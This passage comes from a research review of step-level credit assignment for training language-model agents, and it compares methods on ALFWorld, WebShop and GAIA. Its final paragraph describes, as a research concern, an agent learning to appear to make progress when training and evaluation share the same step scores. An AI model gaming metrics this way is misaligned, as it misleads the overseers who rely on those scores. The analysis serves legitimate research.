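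| GraphHCA | 73.4 → 96.9 | 75.4 → 82.4 | 0.062% of time |
| GACA | 77.6 → 98.2 | 66.1 → 83.6 | About 0.02% of time (at 1.5B) |
| VICT | 77.6 → 93.7 | 66.1 → 83.6 | 11.9–16.7% of time, plus adapters |
| Self-Guide | 83.6 → 95.3 | 65.6 → 80.5 | A short text at every step |

GRPO's reported scores range from 73.4% to 83.6% on ALFWorld and from 65.6% to 75.4% on WebShop, depending on who ran it. HCAPO's 73.8% on WebShop is 7.7 points above one of these GRPO scores and 1.6 points below another. Several studies copied their baselines from earlier papers. GraphHCA's table lists GiGPO at 82.0% on WebShop, which would put GraphHCA only 0.4 points ahead. GACA trained for up to 300 updates and GraphHCA for 150. After 150 updates, the 1.5B GACA model had reached 92.2% on ALFWorld, compared with GraphHCA's 95.7%.

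Li and colleagues combined their method, VICT, with GiGPO, and the combined gain was less than the sum of the separate gains. On ALFWorld, GiGPO alone scored 13.2 points above GRPO, VICT alone 16.1, and the two together 17.0. On WebShop, the separate gains were 6.7 and 17.5 points, and the combined gain was 18.6. Both methods probably correct many of the same mistakes, and on ALFWorld there was little room left for improvement.

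Researchers favour these tests partly because they need relatively little computing power. According to *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026), training takes 12 hours on eight A100 processors for a 1.5B model, or 16 hours on 16 A100s for a 7B model. Both environments also suit the methods unusually well, because actions have predictable results, places recur, and a program can check success exactly. But VICT also improved on GRPO in simulated customer service. With an 8B model, it scored 56.6% to GRPO's 39.1% on retail tasks, and 45.1% to 36.0% on airline tasks.

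### When step credit helps and when it misleads

Crediting individual steps should matter more in longer tasks, because an even division then spreads the result over more irrelevant actions. *My FAULT* (2026), which has the agent diagnose its own errors, beat GRPO and GiGPO by 17 to 42 points on ALFWorld (limit of 30 steps), 9 to 21 on WebShop (15 steps) and 3 to 5 on questions that needed a few searches (4 steps). The three tests differ in many ways besides length, but within ALFWorld, GraphHCA also gained most on the two kinds of chore that take the longest.

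The clearest failure comes from Yin and colleagues' experiments on GAIA, a set of real-world questions that require browsing and several steps of reasoning. A small Gemma model answered 23.4% of them correctly before training. Training with GRPO raised this to 34.3%, while training with GiGPO lowered it to 13.3%.

False matches between states are a more likely cause of this than a lack of repeated states, which would have left GiGPO doing about as well as GRPO. Two runs may reach the same page when one has found half of the answer and the other has found nothing. Comparing their next actions then credits one action for evidence gathered earlier. Sutton described the same error in 1988, in a learner that treats two different situations as one state.

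Discounting may have contributed. With the usual factor of 0.95, a success 39 steps away is worth 14% of its full value, and one six steps away is worth 74%. This rewards an agent for finishing early, which saves time in shopping tasks but is harmful in research tasks. On BrowseComp-Plus, the 8B agent trained with GiGPO stopped after 6.7 turns on average and never opened a document containing the evidence it needed, while the GRPO agent opened one for 25% of the questions. GiGPO's accuracy was 1.6 points below GRPO's with the 8B model but 4.9 points above it with the 32B model. The comparison comes from a paper proposing a competing method, and other settings might have suited GiGPO better.

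Step comparisons are therefore most useful when the program has access to everything that matters about a state, the agent often returns to the same states, and some runs succeed while others fail. Including the run's overall credit limits the damage when a comparison is wrong. If the success check has visible parts, tracing them is more reliable than guessing from similar runs, but this requires writing an adapter.

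### What deployed agents add to the evidence

By late 2026 deployed agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, far longer than any chore in ALFWorld. Better credit assignment could explain this progress, but so could better pretraining, more practice tasks and far more runs per task. The leading laboratories publish little about how they train these agents, so outsiders cannot tell whether they use step-level credit at all.

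Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found repeatedly that the same model completes longer tasks when the software around it better manages its memory, tools and recovery from errors. They also found that researchers respond to the weakness of a single final score by adding scores for steps, both in training and in evaluation. If both use the same definition of progress, an agent could learn to look as though it is making progress, and the evaluation would not detect this. The survey under-represents unpublished industrial work, where most of the relevant experience now lies.
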